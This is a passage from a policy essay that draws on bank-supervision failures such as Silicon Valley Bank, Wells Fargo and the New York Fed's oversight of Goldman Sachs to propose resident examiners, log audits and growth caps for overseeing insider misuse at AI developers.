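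These results concern lending risk, which is easier to measure than executives' honesty, but they suggest that managers behave more cautiously when someone may be checking. An executive who expected a resident examiner to compare the logs with the job schedule might decide against private sessions.

### When examiners know and do not act

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Its assets had tripled in two years to over $200 billion, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

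Examiners had found many of the bank's problems but underestimated how serious some were. They began preparing a private agreement with the bank in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. An examiner at an AI company who found several weeks of missing logs could easily spend seven months preparing a letter about them, and the chief executive might complete any misconduct in that time.

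Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In a 2017 review, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that its examiners had known by January 2010 of 700 internal complaints about the manipulation of sales incentives. The examiners raised the complaints with Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, and accepted her explanation that the bank's culture encouraged complaints and that the bank investigated them. Regulators did not announce a major penalty until September 2016.

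In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and controls. The cap lasted until June 2025. In 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination.

A growth cap is perhaps the most useful of these penalties to copy. A founder who wants to stay ahead of rivals could accept a fine on the company, but might care very much if officials froze its computing power until it restored the logs. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit growth in capabilities and inputs could be used this way if Congress made clear that poor internal controls were sufficient grounds.

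Resident examiners may also grow too close to a bank. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its supervision before the financial crisis. He reported that staff deferred to banks and feared contradicting their superiors. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to soften this finding and fired her, seven months into the job, when she refused. The New York Fed denied firing her for that reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether she had been right about Goldman.

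Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* used in their reporting in 2014. In the recordings, colleagues discuss how to challenge Goldman and then raise their concerns very gently. The recordings cover one team at one bank, and Segarra chose when to record, but they fit Beim's findings.

American law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for the bank for a year after leaving the government. Rotating examiners between companies and using more than one supervisor also help keep examiners independent. Federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, and in 2014 the economist Sumit Agarwal and his colleagues showed that federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. If federal and California examiners took turns at an AI developer, one might notice that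 the other had been lenient.

### What carries over to AI developers

Bank supervisors get much of their influence from licences. A bank cannot take deposits without one, so its managers listen even to informal advice. AI developers need no licence of this kind in the United States. The MONITOR Act would require approval for each release, which would give officials influence over companies that want to sell their models. To reach a company that wants to keep its best model to itself, a licence would have to cover training or internal use, as in the statute Wills proposes.

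Bank examiners also use measures that accountants have developed over decades. They can compare a bank's capital with its loans, or count borrowers who have missed payments for 90 days. No equivalent measures exist for the danger of an AI model. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law calls for evaluations of severe risks, comparable reports and outside audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these depend on methods that do not yet exist. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, cites the difficulty of measurement as a reason to prefer a competitive market of private verifiers to fixed rules.

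The lack of measures is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether a model is safe, but it matters less for supervising people. An examiner can check whether logging was on during a particular week, who had permission to run a model and who approved an exception, much as a bank examiner checks who approved a loan. These checks don't require a theory of what the model might do. Supervision of insiders and leaders may therefore be easier to copy from banking than supervision of the models themselves.

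A private session with a model may be harder to detect than a fraudulent loan, which leaves missing money that someone eventually looks for. The session may leave only a few hours of unexplained computing, in a company that runs many thousands of jobs a day. An examiner would need automatic checks that compared computing with logged use, and would have to keep the results where the company's administrators could not change them.

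### Trade secrets, security and expertise

Developers can object that an evaluator who works at several companies in turn would learn how each of them trains its models. This objection is stronger than it would be at a bank, because a training method can be worth billions of dollars and may be short enough to explain in a single conversation. But bank examiners regularly see rival banks' trading positions and customer names, and can go to prison for disclosing them. US law also lets a bank give examiners its lawyers' confidential advice and keep the right to withhold it from everyone else. An examiner looking for misuse also needs few technical secrets, since she could read records of who ran which model without seeing how the company had trained it.

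The danger from hackers is harder to dismiss. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that intruders had accessed its officials' emails, which included sensitive information about banks' finances. The intruders had been reading them for more than a year. A supervisor that kept the weights of several leading models in one place would attract the world's most capable spies.

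Evaluators could avoid most of this danger by leaving weights and detailed logs on the developer's computers. They would lose some independence because the company would control those machines, but they could keep their own copy of a small tamper-proof summary that showed when logging had stopped. Someone outside both the company and the evaluators' team should log the evaluators' use of models.

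Limited public funding may be the biggest constraint. CAISI's $10 million a year would not pay for resident teams at five companies as well as the testing it already does. Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and developers pay them much more than a government can. The British institute, which has more money and some freedom over pay, has nevertheless recruited a capable staff, and there are few companies to cover. Ten examiners at each of six developers would cost $24 million a year, assuming $400,000 per person including overheads, which is far less than the cost of a single large training run.

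Not all sixty would have to be machine-learning researchers. Someone has to know how an AI developer's systems work, but specialists in computer forensics and fraud know how to find a deleted log, trace an approval and interview a nervous administrator. Banks, police forces and accounting firms employ thousands of these specialists.
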